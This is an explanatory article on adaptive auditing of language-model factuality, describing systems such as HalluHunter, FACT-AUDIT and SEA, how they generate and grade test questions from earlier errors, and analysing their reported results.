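# Adaptive Probing for Auditing the Factuality of Language Models

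## What a factuality audit tests and what makes it adaptive

A factuality audit tests whether a language model, called the target model, produces true statements. The auditor puts questions or claims to the target model, compares each response with an answer that the audit treats as correct, and counts the mismatches. Most audits put the same list of questions to every model. An adaptive audit works in rounds. In each round the auditor, usually a program, puts a batch of questions or claims to the target model, judges the responses, and uses the errors to choose or write the next batch.

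### Factuality and three ways of testing it

Factuality means that a model's assertions agree with established fact. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (2023) ties it to reliable sources such as dictionaries, Wikipedia and textbooks, and excludes disputed matters. This restriction matters because an auditor needs a settled answer to mark against, and a date that historians dispute has none.

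Faithfulness, unlike factuality, is agreement with a text that the user supplies. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary claiming that the regulator rejected the vaccine is unfaithful to the article. If the article had given the wrong year, a faithful summary would have repeated the factual error. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), some researchers took the input text as the "fact", which makes "faithfulness" and "factuality" mean the same thing.

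An auditor can test whether a model knows a fact in three ways. The target model can answer a question from memory ("Which city is the capital of the United States?"), judge from memory whether a claim is true ("Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States"), or judge that claim against a supplied passage. *FACT-AUDIT* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit system of the same name that uses both kinds of claim-judging. Its "claim" setting supplies no evidence, its "evidence" setting adds material from Wikipedia that supports or refutes the claim, and a further setting supplies a simulated social media thread. The target model has to answer Factual, Non-Factual or Not Enough Information and justify its verdict. A correct verdict with a bad justification can still count as a failure.

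A model's factuality score can differ widely depending on whether it answers from memory or from a supplied document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on short questions answered from memory and on long answers that had to stay within a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% from memory and 36.2% with the document, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 62.1%. The document task had models write answers rather than judge claims, so it only roughly approximates evidence-based fact-checking. Still, the gaps are large enough that a factuality score is hard to interpret unless the auditor names the task.

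### One fact as a test case

A test case consists of a question or claim, a reference answer, and a rule for judging the response. HalluHunter, the audit system in *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (2024), builds test cases from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.).

Templates turn the triplet into "Is Washington D.C. the capital of the USA?" Swapping in a wrong city gives "Is London the capital of the USA?", and HalluHunter includes equal numbers of both kinds so that a model that always answers yes gets half of them wrong. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the wrong options from other triplets with the same relation. Open questions must have a single right answer, so HalluHunter generates them only where the relation leads from the subject to exactly one object. For example, it can generate "What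 is the capital of China?" but not "What is the city of China?", because China has one capital but many cities.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, set similar conditions for SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of 4,326 short questions. The question must fix the kind of answer it wants ("which city", not "where"), the answer must not change over time, and a web page must support it. A finished case on those lines looks like this:

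- Question: Which city is the capital of the United States?
- Reference answer: Washington, D.C., with a link to a supporting page.
- Judging rule: "correct" if the response contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it; "incorrect" if anything in the response contradicts it, however tentatively; "not attempted" if the response neither gives the answer in full nor contradicts it.

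The rule settles cases that a casual reader might mark differently:

| Response | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Washington" | Correct | The question makes the rest of the name obvious |
| "Most people would say Washington, D.C., but I'm not sure" | Correct | The full answer is there and nothing contradicts it |
| "Either Washington, D.C. or New York" | Incorrect | The second city contradicts the reference answer |
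| "I would have to look that up" | Not attempted | No answer, no contradiction |

The judge is the program, language model or person that applies the rule for grading answers. HalluHunter uses exact matching for yes/no and multiple-choice questions. For open answers, it measures similarity of spelling and meaning, or asks ChatGPT whether two answers are equivalent, since equivalent answers such as "Great Britain" and "United Kingdom" can be spelled very differently. *AraDynFact* (2026), an evaluation of factual knowledge in Arabic, gives its judge the facts behind each question instead of a single correct answer.

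A recorded failure is a response that the judge marks wrong. It may not be a real error by the target model, since the judge or the reference answer may be wrong. The failure rate is the number of recorded failures divided by the number of test cases asked, and it depends heavily on how the judge counts refusals. In Cheng and colleagues' memory test, GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and declined to commit to an answer on 67.6%. A judge with only two verdicts, correct and not correct, would report a failure rate of 84% for that model, while counting only wrong answers would give about 16%.

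### Fixed, synthetic and adaptive test sets

In a fixed test set, such as SimpleQA, the auditor chooses every case before testing the target model and gives every model the same cases. A purely synthetic test set comes from a program or model that receives no feedback from the target model. For example, a language-model agent wrote the 6,000 questions for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A synthetic set can also be fixed, as AA-Omniscience is. In an adaptive test set, later cases depend on the target model's earlier responses.

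"Dynamic" is a looser term than "adaptive". *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a dynamic benchmark as a dataset plus a transformation that alters it over time. One of its examples, LiveBench, adds new questions every few months, but it isn't adaptive because those questions don't depend on a given model's earlier answers. SimpleQA is a borderline case. Its writers used feedback from models to select questions, keeping each one only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong, but the list was then fixed. Some adaptive tests don't look for failures. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) describes methods that pick each next item from an existing question bank to estimate a model's overall score with fewer questions.

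One reason to make an audit adaptive is that there are too many facts to ask about. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, built a system called Stochastic Error Ascent (SEA) to search a copy of English Wikipedia with 7.1 million documents and 28.8 million paragraphs. They scored a paragraph on 25 generated questions, so covering every paragraph once would take about 720 million questions. Their budget in one comparison was 20,000 calls to the target model.

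An adaptive audit can find more errors with the same number of questions if the errors cluster. Suppose a model errs on 1% of all possible questions. A thousand random questions will turn up about ten errors. If the auditor then finds an area where the model errs 20% of the time, the next thousand questions, asked in that area, will turn up about 200. HalluHunter assumes this kind of clustering, since a model that gets the atomic mass of hydrogen wrong may well struggle with oxygen too. If errors fell at random, feedback from earlier answers wouldn't help, and an adaptive audit would do no better than random sampling.

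Performance is uneven at a coarse level. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best accuracy in September 2026 was 67% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, whose questions come from academic and industry sources, while the top score in a Google DeepMind test of getting easy questions right every time was 92.4%. These scores don't show how finely errors cluster around particular entities or relations, and the search methods depend on that finer pattern.

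The remaining reason is leakage. A published question can end up in the training data of later models, a problem known as data contamination. Chen and colleagues count both exact copies and superficial rewordings as contamination. Questions written during the test are less likely to have leaked beforehand. An auditor testing a model's memory usually still wants the model to have seen the facts behind the questions, which is why Cheng and colleagues required Wikipedia to support every answer in their memory test.

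### The adaptive rule

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, state the idea formally for ProbeLLM, a system that divides its questions between new topics and known weaknesses. Write x for the input of a test case and f for the target model, so that f(x) is the response. Write y*(x) for the reference answer and V for the judge, which compares the two and returns 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The failure indicator simply flips that verdict:

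fail(x) = 1 if V(f(x), y*(x)) = 0, and fail(x) = 0 otherwise.

After t test cases, the audit has a history of inputs and outcomes:

Hₜ = {(x₁, fail(x₁)), …, (xₜ, fail(xₜ))}

and it obtains the next case from

xₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | Hₜ).

π is the policy, the audit's rule for choosing test cases. The dot stands for any possible test case and the vertical bar means "given", so π(· | Hₜ) assigns a probability to every case the audit might use next, given the history so far, Hₜ. The tilde means that the audit draws the next case according to those probabilities. Before the first response the history is empty, so the policy can only supply seed cases, which predate any feedback. A fixed or purely synthetic test set fits the same notation, with a policy that ignores Hₜ.

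Real systems depart from this in small ways. Many update after a batch of questions. HalluHunter, for example, asks 1,000 new questions of a given type in each loop. Some record more than pass or fail. FACT-AUDIT stores the response, a score from 1 to 10 and a written comment, so the next question can be based on how the target model went wrong. The value of f(x) can also change when a question is reworded, so Song and colleagues rephrase each question several times to guard against accidental errors.

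*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a close variant in which the policy picks a group of inputs and then samples a case from it. It defines a failure mode as a group that is large enough to matter and on which the system's average score falls below a threshold. Huang and colleagues instead define a failure mode by how the model fails, as a recurring pattern of failures with a common error mechanism. From here on, "failure mode" means a kind of error that several recorded failures share.

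The formula does not specify what the feedback changes. In the smallest case, it changes the next question but not the subject. *SEAM* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with models that read images. Shown a tennis player in black shoes, the target model named the colour correctly and rejected the claim that the shoes were white. The system then wrote a question that assumed the shoes were white, and the model accepted the assumption. With the same images and query budgets, SEAM's average rate of valid failures was 89.2% higher than that of the original questions from fixed benchmarks. Some of that gain may come from pressure, since a model that knows the answer can still accept a false premise.

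Feedback can also move the search to a different set of facts. After a wrong answer, HalluHunter looks for entities similar to the subject of the failed triplet, and it reserves some of its draws for relations on which the target model does badly. SEA retrieves paragraphs similar to those that led to earlier errors. At the widest scale, feedback changes the categories under test. FACT-AUDIT starts with complex claims, fake news and social rumours, and after working through its scenarios, it uses the low-scoring cases to propose new scenarios. It also rewrites individual questions, so a single system can adapt at more than one scale.

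### Two rounds of an invented audit

Suppose an auditor wants to test general knowledge about countries and can afford five questions a round. The responses below are made up.

| Round | Question | Reference answer | Response | Recorded failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which city is the capital of the United States? | Washington, D.C. | Washington, D.C. | No |
| 1 | Which city is the capital of Nigeria? | Abuja | Lagos | Yes |
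| 1 | What is the currency of Japan? | Yen | Yen | No |
| 1 | What is the official language of Brazil? | Portuguese | Portuguese | No |
| 1 | What is the longest river in France? | Loire | Loire | No |
| 2 | Name the capital city of Nigeria. | Abuja | Lagos | Yes |
| 2 | Which city is the capital of Pakistan? | Islamabad | Karachi | Yes |
| 2 | Which city is the capital of Myanmar? | Naypyidaw | Naypyidaw | No |
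| 2 | Which city is the capital of Morocco? | Rabat | Casablanca | Yes |
| 2 | Which ocean borders Kenya? | Indian Ocean | Indian Ocean | No |

Round 1 consists of seed cases and leaves a history of five pairs with one failure. The wrong answer, Lagos, is Nigeria's largest city and was its capital until 1991, so the model might be giving out-of-date capitals or naming the biggest city.

Round 2 follows up by rewording the Nigeria question and then asking about other capitals. Pakistan and Myanmar also moved their capitals away from their largest cities, so neither can separate the two explanations. Morocco can, because Casablanca is its largest city but has never been its capital. The response "Casablanca" favours the big-city explanation, but one case is weak evidence, and the correct answer on Myanmar shows that the error doesn't always occur. The Kenya question reserves one-fifth of the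 round for testing outside the area where the error appeared.

The failure rate rose from 20% to 60% between rounds because the audit targeted areas where the model had already failed, not because the model got worse. Two of the four recorded failures concern Abuja, so the four do not represent separate gaps in knowledge. This overlap is an example of redundancy, the extent to which test cases repeat one another's facts, wording or failure mode. Coverage is the share of a stated domain that the test set includes. If the domain is the capitals of the 193 UN member states, the ten questions cover five of them, or under 3%.

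In round 3, the auditor could ask about more capitals or add a category for facts where a more famous answer competes with the right one. That category would include many facts besides capitals, so the auditor could use it to test whether the big-city error is part of a wider failure mode.

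## Writing new test cases from the model's earlier answers

At the end of the invented audit, the auditor could either ask more questions of the same kind or add a new category. FACT-AUDIT does both, and a language model makes each decision. Lin and colleagues divided the work among five "agents", all of them GPT-4o with different instructions. The Appraiser keeps the list of categories, the Inquirer writes seed cases, the Quality Inspector checks the seeds, the Evaluator grades the target model's responses, and the Prober uses those grades to write further cases.

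### How the agents build a test set

The Appraiser's starting list covers three subjects: complex claims (assertions that take several sources or steps to check), fake news and social rumours. It divides each subject into categories, which Lin and colleagues call test scenarios. For example, multi-step reasoning is a category of complex claim, and news with a mismatched headline or caption is a category of fake news.

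For each category, the Inquirer writes ten seed cases. Each case has a claim, a "key point" that summarises what the model has to check, a test mode (claim, evidence or simulated thread), and any supporting material. In evidence mode, the Inquirer has to quote more than three passages word for word, some supporting the claim, some refuting it and some neutral. A language model can easily make up such quotations, so the Quality Inspector searches Wikipedia and then has GPT-4o examine the evidence. The Inspector also checks that the ten topics differ and rewrites cases that fall short.

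The Inquirer runs at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Every audit also begins with the same categories, so different target models should receive nearly the same seeds at first, and their test sets diverge only later.

The target model then gives a verdict and a justification for each case. To produce a reference answer for grading, the Evaluator has three copies of GPT-4o vote on an answer and a fourth check it and revise it if necessary. The Evaluator then compares the response with this reference answer and assigns a grade from 1 to 10. It is instructed to give no more than 3 if the verdict is wrong, or if the verdict is right but the justification is poor. Deciding whether a justification is poor takes a lot of judgement, because the Evaluator has to consider completeness and relevance as well as correctness. The whole record, including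 the Evaluator's comment, is stored in what Lin and colleagues call the memory pool.

The Prober then receives ten earlier cases from the category, with their key points and grades, and writes one new case in whichever of the three test modes it chooses. It is instructed to aim for a grade below 3 and not to repeat the topics of the earlier cases. The new case must also stay within the category, and a human fact-checker with common sense must be able to settle it.

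The Prober's prompt includes an instruction to study how the target model reasoned, using the model's answer and the Evaluator's comment. But the published template has slots only for the earlier cases, their key points and their grades. If the system used the template as printed, the Prober's input showed which cases the target model had failed but not how it had failed them, which is much less detailed feedback than the memory pool could supply.

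The target model answers the new case, the Evaluator grades it, and the result joins the pool before the Prober writes another. In the published algorithm, the Quality Inspector checks only the seeds, so the Prober's cases reach the target model unchecked.

Lin and colleagues call each round an iteration and allow up to 30 per category. Their reported case counts are all multiples of 30, which suggests that the ten seeds count towards the limit and leave 20 cases for the Prober.

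After the cycle has run for every category, the Appraiser receives the list of categories with the average grade for each, plus a selection of cases that received poor grades. It either proposes a new category or answers "stop". A separate check admits a proposed category only if it covers an important part of the subject, differs enough from the existing categories and needs only text. An admitted category gets ten seeds, and the cycle starts again. The expansion ends when the Appraiser has answered "stop" three times.

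### One category through a full cycle

Suppose the category is multi-step reasoning. The table below shows five of its 30 cases, all in claim mode, with invented claims and responses.

| Case | Writer | Claim | Correct verdict | Target model's response | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inquirer | The capital of the country that hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics lies on the coast. | Non-Factual | Factual. Barcelona is a Mediterranean port. | 2 |
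| 2 | Inquirer | The river that flows through Vienna empties into the Black Sea. | Factual | Factual. The Danube crosses Italy on its way there. | 3 |
| 3 | Inquirer | The discoverer of penicillin came from Scotland. | Factual | Factual. Alexander Fleming came from Ayrshire. | 9 |
| 11 | Prober | The author of *Frankenstein* was alive when the French Revolution began. | Non-Factual | Non-Factual. Mary Shelley was born in 1797, eight years later. | 9 |
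| 12 | Prober | The shipyard that built the *Titanic* was in England. | Non-Factual | Factual. The White Star Line had its headquarters in Liverpool. | 2 |

Case 1 fails on the verdict because Spain's capital, Madrid, is far inland. In case 2 the verdict is right, but the Danube doesn't cross Italy, so the Evaluator gives the response a 3, which also counts as a failure.

Before writing case 11, the Prober receives the ten seeds and their grades. The rule against repeating topics excludes the Olympics and rivers, so it tries literary history, and the target model passes. Case 12 is about shipping, and the model confuses the company that owned the ship with the Belfast yard that built it. The mistake resembles the one in case 1, where the model gave the host city instead of the capital.

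Suppose six of the 30 cases end with a grade of 3 or below, the verdict was right in two of those six, and the average grade is 6.4. The Appraiser receives this average and failures such as cases 1 and 12. It might propose a category called "related-entity confusion", for claims in which a familiar entity related to the right answer is easy to mistake for it. If the check finds this category different enough from multi-step reasoning, the Inquirer writes ten seeds for it.

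### Three measures and thirteen models

Lin and colleagues report three numbers for each target model. The Insight Mastery Rate is the share of cases graded 3 or below, so despite its name, a higher value means the target model did worse. The Justification Flaw Rate is the share of all cases in which the verdict was right but a poor justification brought the grade down to 3 or below. "Grade" is the average grade. In the invented category these come to 20%, 6.7% and 6.4. The Insight Mastery Rate minus the Justification Flaw Rate is the share of cases with a wrong verdict, here 13.3%.

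In July 2025, Lin and colleagues published results for thirteen models released in 2023 and 2024. Auditing one model took about six hours and cost about $25, or roughly two and a half cents per case.

| Target model | Cases | Insight Mastery Rate | Justification Flaw Rate | Wrong verdicts (difference) | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 990 | 12.02% | 3.55% | 8.47% | 7.21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,200 | 16.00% | 3.50% | 12.50% | 7.17 |
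| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 990 | 24.34% | 5.96% | 18.38% | 6.78 |
| Gemini-Pro | 1,020 | 27.25% | 8.62% | 18.63% | 6.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,020 | 31.76% | 8.14% | 23.62% | 5.91 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 1,170 | 34.10% | 12.38% | 21.72% | 5.83 |
| Llama3-8B | 1,200 | 38.67% | 15.60% | 23.07% | 5.25 |
| Gemma2-9B | 990 | 39.70% | 26.78% | 12.92% | 4.94 |
| Llama2-7B | 1,020 | 45.49% | 20.68% | 24.81% | 4.88 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1,050 | 47.52% | 16.77% | 30.75% | 4.91 |
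| GLM4-9B | 840 | 51.67% | 15.24% | 36.43% | 4.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,170 | 54.79% | 23.34% | 31.45% | 4.34 |
| Llama2-13B | 810 | 57.28% | 19.50% | 37.78% | 4.25 |

GPT-4o failed 119 of its 990 cases, the lowest rate of the thirteen models, but it also wrote the questions and reference answers and graded the responses. The two Llama 2 models were at the other end of the range. Lin and colleagues list them under the names of the base models, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions, so some of their failures may reflect trouble with the task's format rather than with the facts.

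Counting poor justifications as failures changes the ranking considerably. Gemma2-9B comes eighth on the Insight Mastery Rate, yet it has the third-lowest share of wrong verdicts, well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. About two-thirds of its recorded failures are right verdicts with justifications that the Evaluator rated poorly. For GPT-4o the share is about 30%. (A supplementary table gives 72.3%, which is inconsistent with the main results and probably an error.) The difference between the two rates is a better guide to which model calls true claims false, because the headline figure also measures the quality of justifications.

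All thirteen models failed more often on complex claims than on fake news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, failed on 32.71% of complex claims and 15.00% of fake news. Lin and colleagues suggest that complex claims require more reasoning, while fake news is more explicit about the facts at issue.

### Test modes, seeds and new categories

In the main experiment the agents chose the test mode for each case. Lin and colleagues also ran three of the models with the mode fixed, which gave these Insight Mastery Rates:

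| Target model | Claim alone | With evidence | With simulated thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.80% | 38.16% | 45.29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.86% | 20.83% | 39.58% |
| GPT-4o | 23.05% | 10.61% | 15.40% |

Evidence roughly halved the failure rate overall, but this pattern did not always hold. On social rumours, Qwen2.5-7B failed 44.76% of cases with evidence and only 20.95% with a thread. On complex claims, the same model failed more often with a thread (55.62%) than with the claim alone (49.67%).

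The mix of modes therefore strongly affects the headline rate. GPT-4o's 12.02% in the main experiment is much closer to its rate with evidence than to its rate from memory, so its test set probably had more cases with evidence than without. The 12.02% does not measure how often GPT-4o misremembers facts.

Lin and colleagues tested whether machine-written seeds bias the audit by replacing them with the same number of questions from Pinocchio, a human-curated fact-checking benchmark, for three target models. The failure rates hardly changed. They were 55.24% with machine seeds and 55.83% with human ones for Llama3.1-8B, 38.97% and 39.62% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 14.05% and 14.24% for GPT-4o. Most of the machine-seed figures match the main results for complex claims, so the comparison seems to leave out fake news and rumours. If seeds make up a third of each test set, a difference of two percentage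 points between the failure rates on the two kinds of seed would change the overall rate by about 0.7 points, so the seeds were probably about equally hard. The comparison can't show whether the Prober's cases were harder than either kind of seed, because the Prober wrote the rest of the test set in both conditions.

The evidence on new categories is more mixed. For Qwen2.5-72B, the Appraiser added eight categories on which the model did worse than average: four of complex claim, three of fake news and one of social rumour. One of them, aggregated statistical reasoning, was one of the two hardest categories of complex claim, along with multi-step reasoning. This is the best example of the feedback working as intended, since a fixed list of categories would have missed it.

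But the Appraiser also added categories that were no harder than average, and the case counts show roughly how many. At 30 cases per category, Qwen2.5-72B finished with 16 categories of complex claim, 16 of fake news and 8 of social rumour. Some other models finished with only 10, 10 and 7, so the starting list that all the models shared can't have been longer than that. The Appraiser must have added at least 13 categories for Qwen2.5-72B, and eight of them were harder than average. About half of the categories chosen without feedback would be harder than average, so eight out of 13 or more is weak evidence that the Appraiser can find a model's weak spots.

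Weaker models did not end up with longer lists. Llama2-13B, which failed most often, finished with 27 categories, while Qwen2.5-72B, which failed less often than every model except GPT-4o, finished with 40. Some of this may be chance, because the Appraiser runs at a temperature of 1, so its answers vary. A limit may also have cut the expansion short, since seven of the thirteen models finished with exactly 16 categories of complex claim and none finished with more. The published settings don't list such a limit.

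### Why the failure rate falls

Lin and colleagues found that the target model's failure rate fell over the iterations and then levelled off. One would expect it to rise, because the Prober is meant to write cases that the model will fail, and it has more grades to learn from as the audit goes on. The target model can't have improved, because nothing in the audit retrains it, so either the cases or the grading must have changed.

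Lin and colleagues take the curve as a sign of thoroughness. They argue that as the test set expands, it evaluates the model more comprehensively and isolates the problematic cases that represent the model's inherent weaknesses. The curve could also mean that the later cases were easier than the seeds.

Some arithmetic narrows the disagreement. Write Rₙ for the failure rate over the first n cases, and keep fail(x) as the failure indicator. One more case changes the rate by

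Rₙ₊₁ − Rₙ = (fail(xₙ₊₁) − Rₙ) / (n + 1).

The running rate can keep falling only if new cases fail less often than the earlier ones did. Suppose four of the ten seeds fail, a rate of 40%, and the rate over all 30 cases is 20%. That makes six failures in all, so only two of the Prober's 20 cases failed, a rate of 10%. Dividing by n + 1 also flattens the curve whatever the Prober does, since the thirtieth case can't move the rate by more than about three percentage points. A running rate that levels off is therefore poor evidence that the audit has found the model's true failure rate. If the published curve instead shows each iteration separately, it shows directly that the later cases failed less often.

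The Prober's cases produced fewer failures than the seeds, and it is unclear why. One possibility, close to what Lin and colleagues have in mind, is that the seeds may have concentrated on notoriously difficult topics and the Prober, barred from repeating them, may have spread out into more ordinary ones. Subject matter can make a difference of this size. Qwen2.5-7B failed 52.73% of cases about politics and 24.32% of cases about healthcare. The failure rate would then be lower because the test set was broader. Even so, the Prober would have moved away from the model's failures, whereas the importance-sampling argument behind FACT-AUDIT relies on moving towards them.

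The ban on repeated topics is the most likely cause. If errors cluster, the ban keeps the Prober from returning to the topics where it would probably find more. A drift from claim mode to evidence mode could have a similar effect, because it would make the cases much easier even if the claims stayed the same.

*AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system with very similar prompts, tested models on following instructions, mathematics and coding. Its question-writer also aims for a score below 3, and a score of 3 or below counts as a failure. Yet the target models' average scores fell over the search, so the questions got harder. AutoDetect ranks the earlier cases by score before it writes a new one, and it forbids repeated verbs but not repeated topics, so it can keep testing a weakness once it has found one. The tasks also differ. A writer can make an instruction harder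 by adding another constraint, whereas a harder factual claim has to involve something that the target model hasn't learned or tends to get wrong.

GPT-4o may also be a poor judge of what is hard. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked language models to label 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.1 did best, scoring 0.578 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the models struggled to recognise the hard questions, and the newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. The study concerned difficulty for students, not for language models, and labelling a question is a different task from writing one. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a test case is hard just because the Prober was told to write a hard one.

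An experiment could separate these explanations, using much material that already exists in the memory pools. An auditor would take the ten seeds and the last ten cases from every category in one model's audit. Qwen2.5-7B has 34 categories, which gives 340 of each, and about 300 are enough to detect a drop from 30% to 20% four times out of five. Human fact-checkers would remove the cases with wrong reference answers. The auditor would then mix the remaining cases, put them to the target model again, and have the answers graded without showing which cases came first. Finally, the auditor would compare seeds with later cases of the same test mode and broad subject. If the gap disappears in that comparison, the fall came from a change in the mix of cases, which would favour the explanation that the test set became broader. If the gap remains, the later cases were easier.

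A panel of other models should answer the same cases. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) notes that educational testers must know how difficult new questions are before using them, and according to Wang and colleagues, they usually find out by trying the questions on test-takers. The panel would stand in for those test-takers. If its members also did better on the later cases, the difference would come from the cases rather than from something peculiar to the target model.

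To find out whether the grades help the Prober at all, the auditor would have to run new audits from the same seeds with three versions of the Prober. One would get the real grades, one would get the grades shuffled among the earlier cases, and one would get the real grades but no ban on repeated topics. If the Prober found as many failures with shuffled grades as with real ones, the grades would not be helping. If lifting the ban raised the failure rate, the ban would explain at least part of the fall, and the auditor would have to decide how much repetition to accept in exchange for more failures. At Lin and colleagues' prices, the three audits would cost about $75 for each target model.

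## Searching stored facts near earlier errors

FACT-AUDIT's Prober generates its own claims, and the ban on repeated topics steers it away from subjects the target model has just failed on. HalluHunter and SEA take their facts from an existing store, and after an error they look for more facts close to the one the model got wrong. HalluHunter uses triplets from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and SEA uses the text of English Wikipedia.

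Both systems rely on errors clustering among related facts, but they measure relatedness differently. HalluHunter counts two facts as related if they share a relation, such as "prime factor", or if their subjects have similar links in the knowledge graph. SEA compares paragraphs by the similarity of their text. If errors cluster by the measure a system uses, the failure rate should rise from round to round, whereas in FACT-AUDIT it fell.

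### From a triplet to a question

HalluHunter starts from a topic that the auditor names. For "occupation: emperor", it retrieves facts about emperors from Wikidata, such as the triplet (Napoleon, place of birth, Ajaccio). The experiments in *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* used separate graphs for the humanities, social science and STEM, each with more than 500,000 triplets and more than 10,000 entities.

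Fixed rules turn each triplet into a question. One tool labels the part of speech of the relation, so that the program can choose between "is" and "does". Another works out whether the missing entity is a person, a place or a thing, which settles the choice between "who", "where" and "what". The triplet (Napoleon, native language, Corsican) gives three questions:

| Format | Question | Reference answer | Success rate of a blind guess |
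|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is Corsican the native language of Napoleon? | Yes | 50% |
| Multiple-choice | What is the native language of Napoleon? (Latin, Chinese, Corsican or Marathi) | Corsican | 25% |
| Open | What is the native language of Napoleon? | Corsican | Close to 0% |

For a two-step question, the program joins two triplets that share an entity. From (Michelle Obama, spouse, Barack Obama) and (Barack Obama, educated at, Harvard University), it makes "Where was Michelle Obama's spouse educated at?", which requires the target model to identify the spouse first. Barack Obama also studied at Columbia University and Occidental College, so the question has too many correct answers to work as an open question. It works as multiple-choice if Harvard is the only one of his universities among the options. To write an open question about where someone's child studied, the program would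 have to look up every child and check that they all lead to the same single answer. The published results for chained questions cover only the yes/no and multiple-choice formats.

The developers also tried having ChatGPT write questions directly from triplets, but three annotators found that 26 of its 200 questions did not match the instructions. Questions built with fixed rules kept the intended meaning in 98.5% of cases, but some had grammatical mistakes. Filtering with a grammar checker would have removed about half of all the questions, so HalluHunter has ChatGPT rephrase the rule-built ones instead. The facts and reference answers still come from Wikidata, so they are only as accurate as its entries.

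### How HalluHunter picks the next fact

In the seed round, HalluHunter draws triplets at random. Each later round follows the same steps:

1. Remove every triplet that the audit has already used.
2. Judge the responses from the last round and update the target model's running accuracy on each relation.
3. Go through the last round's questions one by one and choose a pool of unused triplets for each replacement. With probability 0.2, the pool is the triplets whose relation has an accuracy below 0.4. Otherwise, if the model got the old question wrong, the pool is the triplets whose subject is among the ten entities most similar to the old subject. If the model got it right, the pool is every unused triplet.
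4. Write a new question from that pool in the same format as the old one.

The program finds similar subjects using QuatE, a method that learns a list of numbers for each entity from its links in the graph. Entities with similar links tend to get similar numbers, so hydrogen should get numbers close to oxygen's. After a wrong answer about hydrogen's atomic mass, the next question may concern any stored fact about oxygen, including its atomic mass, because the rule restricts only the subject.

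The paper calls the 0.2 an "exploration constant", which is confusing because that branch returns the search to relations already known to be weak. The search explores mainly after correct answers. Suppose a model gets 70% of the seed questions right. Of the next 1,000 questions, about 200 should come from weak relations, 240 from subjects near missed ones, and 560 from the whole pool at random. If accuracy then drops to 40%, the number of random questions falls to 320 and the number near missed subjects rises to 480, so the search becomes more targeted as it finds more errors.

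Errors on chained questions give the search a less precise signal. If a model gets the question about where Michelle Obama's spouse studied wrong, the error may come from a missing fact about whom she married, a missing fact about where he studied, or a failure to combine the two. The rule directs the search to subjects similar to Michelle Obama in all three cases.

### Accuracy over five adaptive rounds

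*Identifying the Achilles' Heel* first appeared in 2024. The version published in July 2026 covers nine models from 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, and Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning. Each model answered 1,000 questions per format and domain in every round, for a total of 54,000 one-step questions across the seed round and five adaptive rounds. The calls to all nine models cost about $400, less than a tenth of a cent per question.

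This table gives the median accuracy across models and formats:

| Round | Humanities | Social science | STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.712 | 0.699 | 0.649 |
| 1 | 0.542 | 0.524 | 0.478 |
| 2 | 0.516 | 0.462 | 0.428 |
| 3 | 0.492 | 0.439 | 0.406 |
| 4 | 0.495 | 0.405 | 0.415 |
| 5 | 0.462 | 0.384 | 0.373 |

More than half of each drop in accuracy came in the first adaptive round. The seed round is a fair control because removing a few thousand triplets barely changes a pool of half a million. If HalluHunter had kept drawing at random, accuracy should have stayed near its starting level.

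The medians mix formats with very different guessing rates, so it helps to look at one model. On humanities questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 65.8% for yes/no, from 82.9% to 54.1% for multiple-choice and from 50.8% to 9.1% for open questions. A rough correction for guessing assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If a is the accuracy and g the success rate of a blind guess, the share of answers it knows is

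k = (a − g) / (1 − g).

By this formula, the share GPT-4o knew fell from 69% to 32% on yes/no questions, from 77% to 39% on multiple-choice questions and from 51% to 9% on open questions. The yes/no format makes the fall look much smaller than it is. It also makes the headline figure in *Identifying the Achilles' Heel*, errors on up to 55% of questions, understate how badly the models did on open questions in the last round.

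The fall on open questions is hard to reconcile with the algorithm as printed. GPT-4o scored 50.8% in the seed round, so the algorithm should have drawn about 406 of the next 1,000 humanities questions at random. At the same accuracy, GPT-4o would have answered about 206 of those correctly, but it got 204 right in the whole round. It would have had to miss nearly all of the other 594 questions, which were on weak relations and on subjects near those it had missed.

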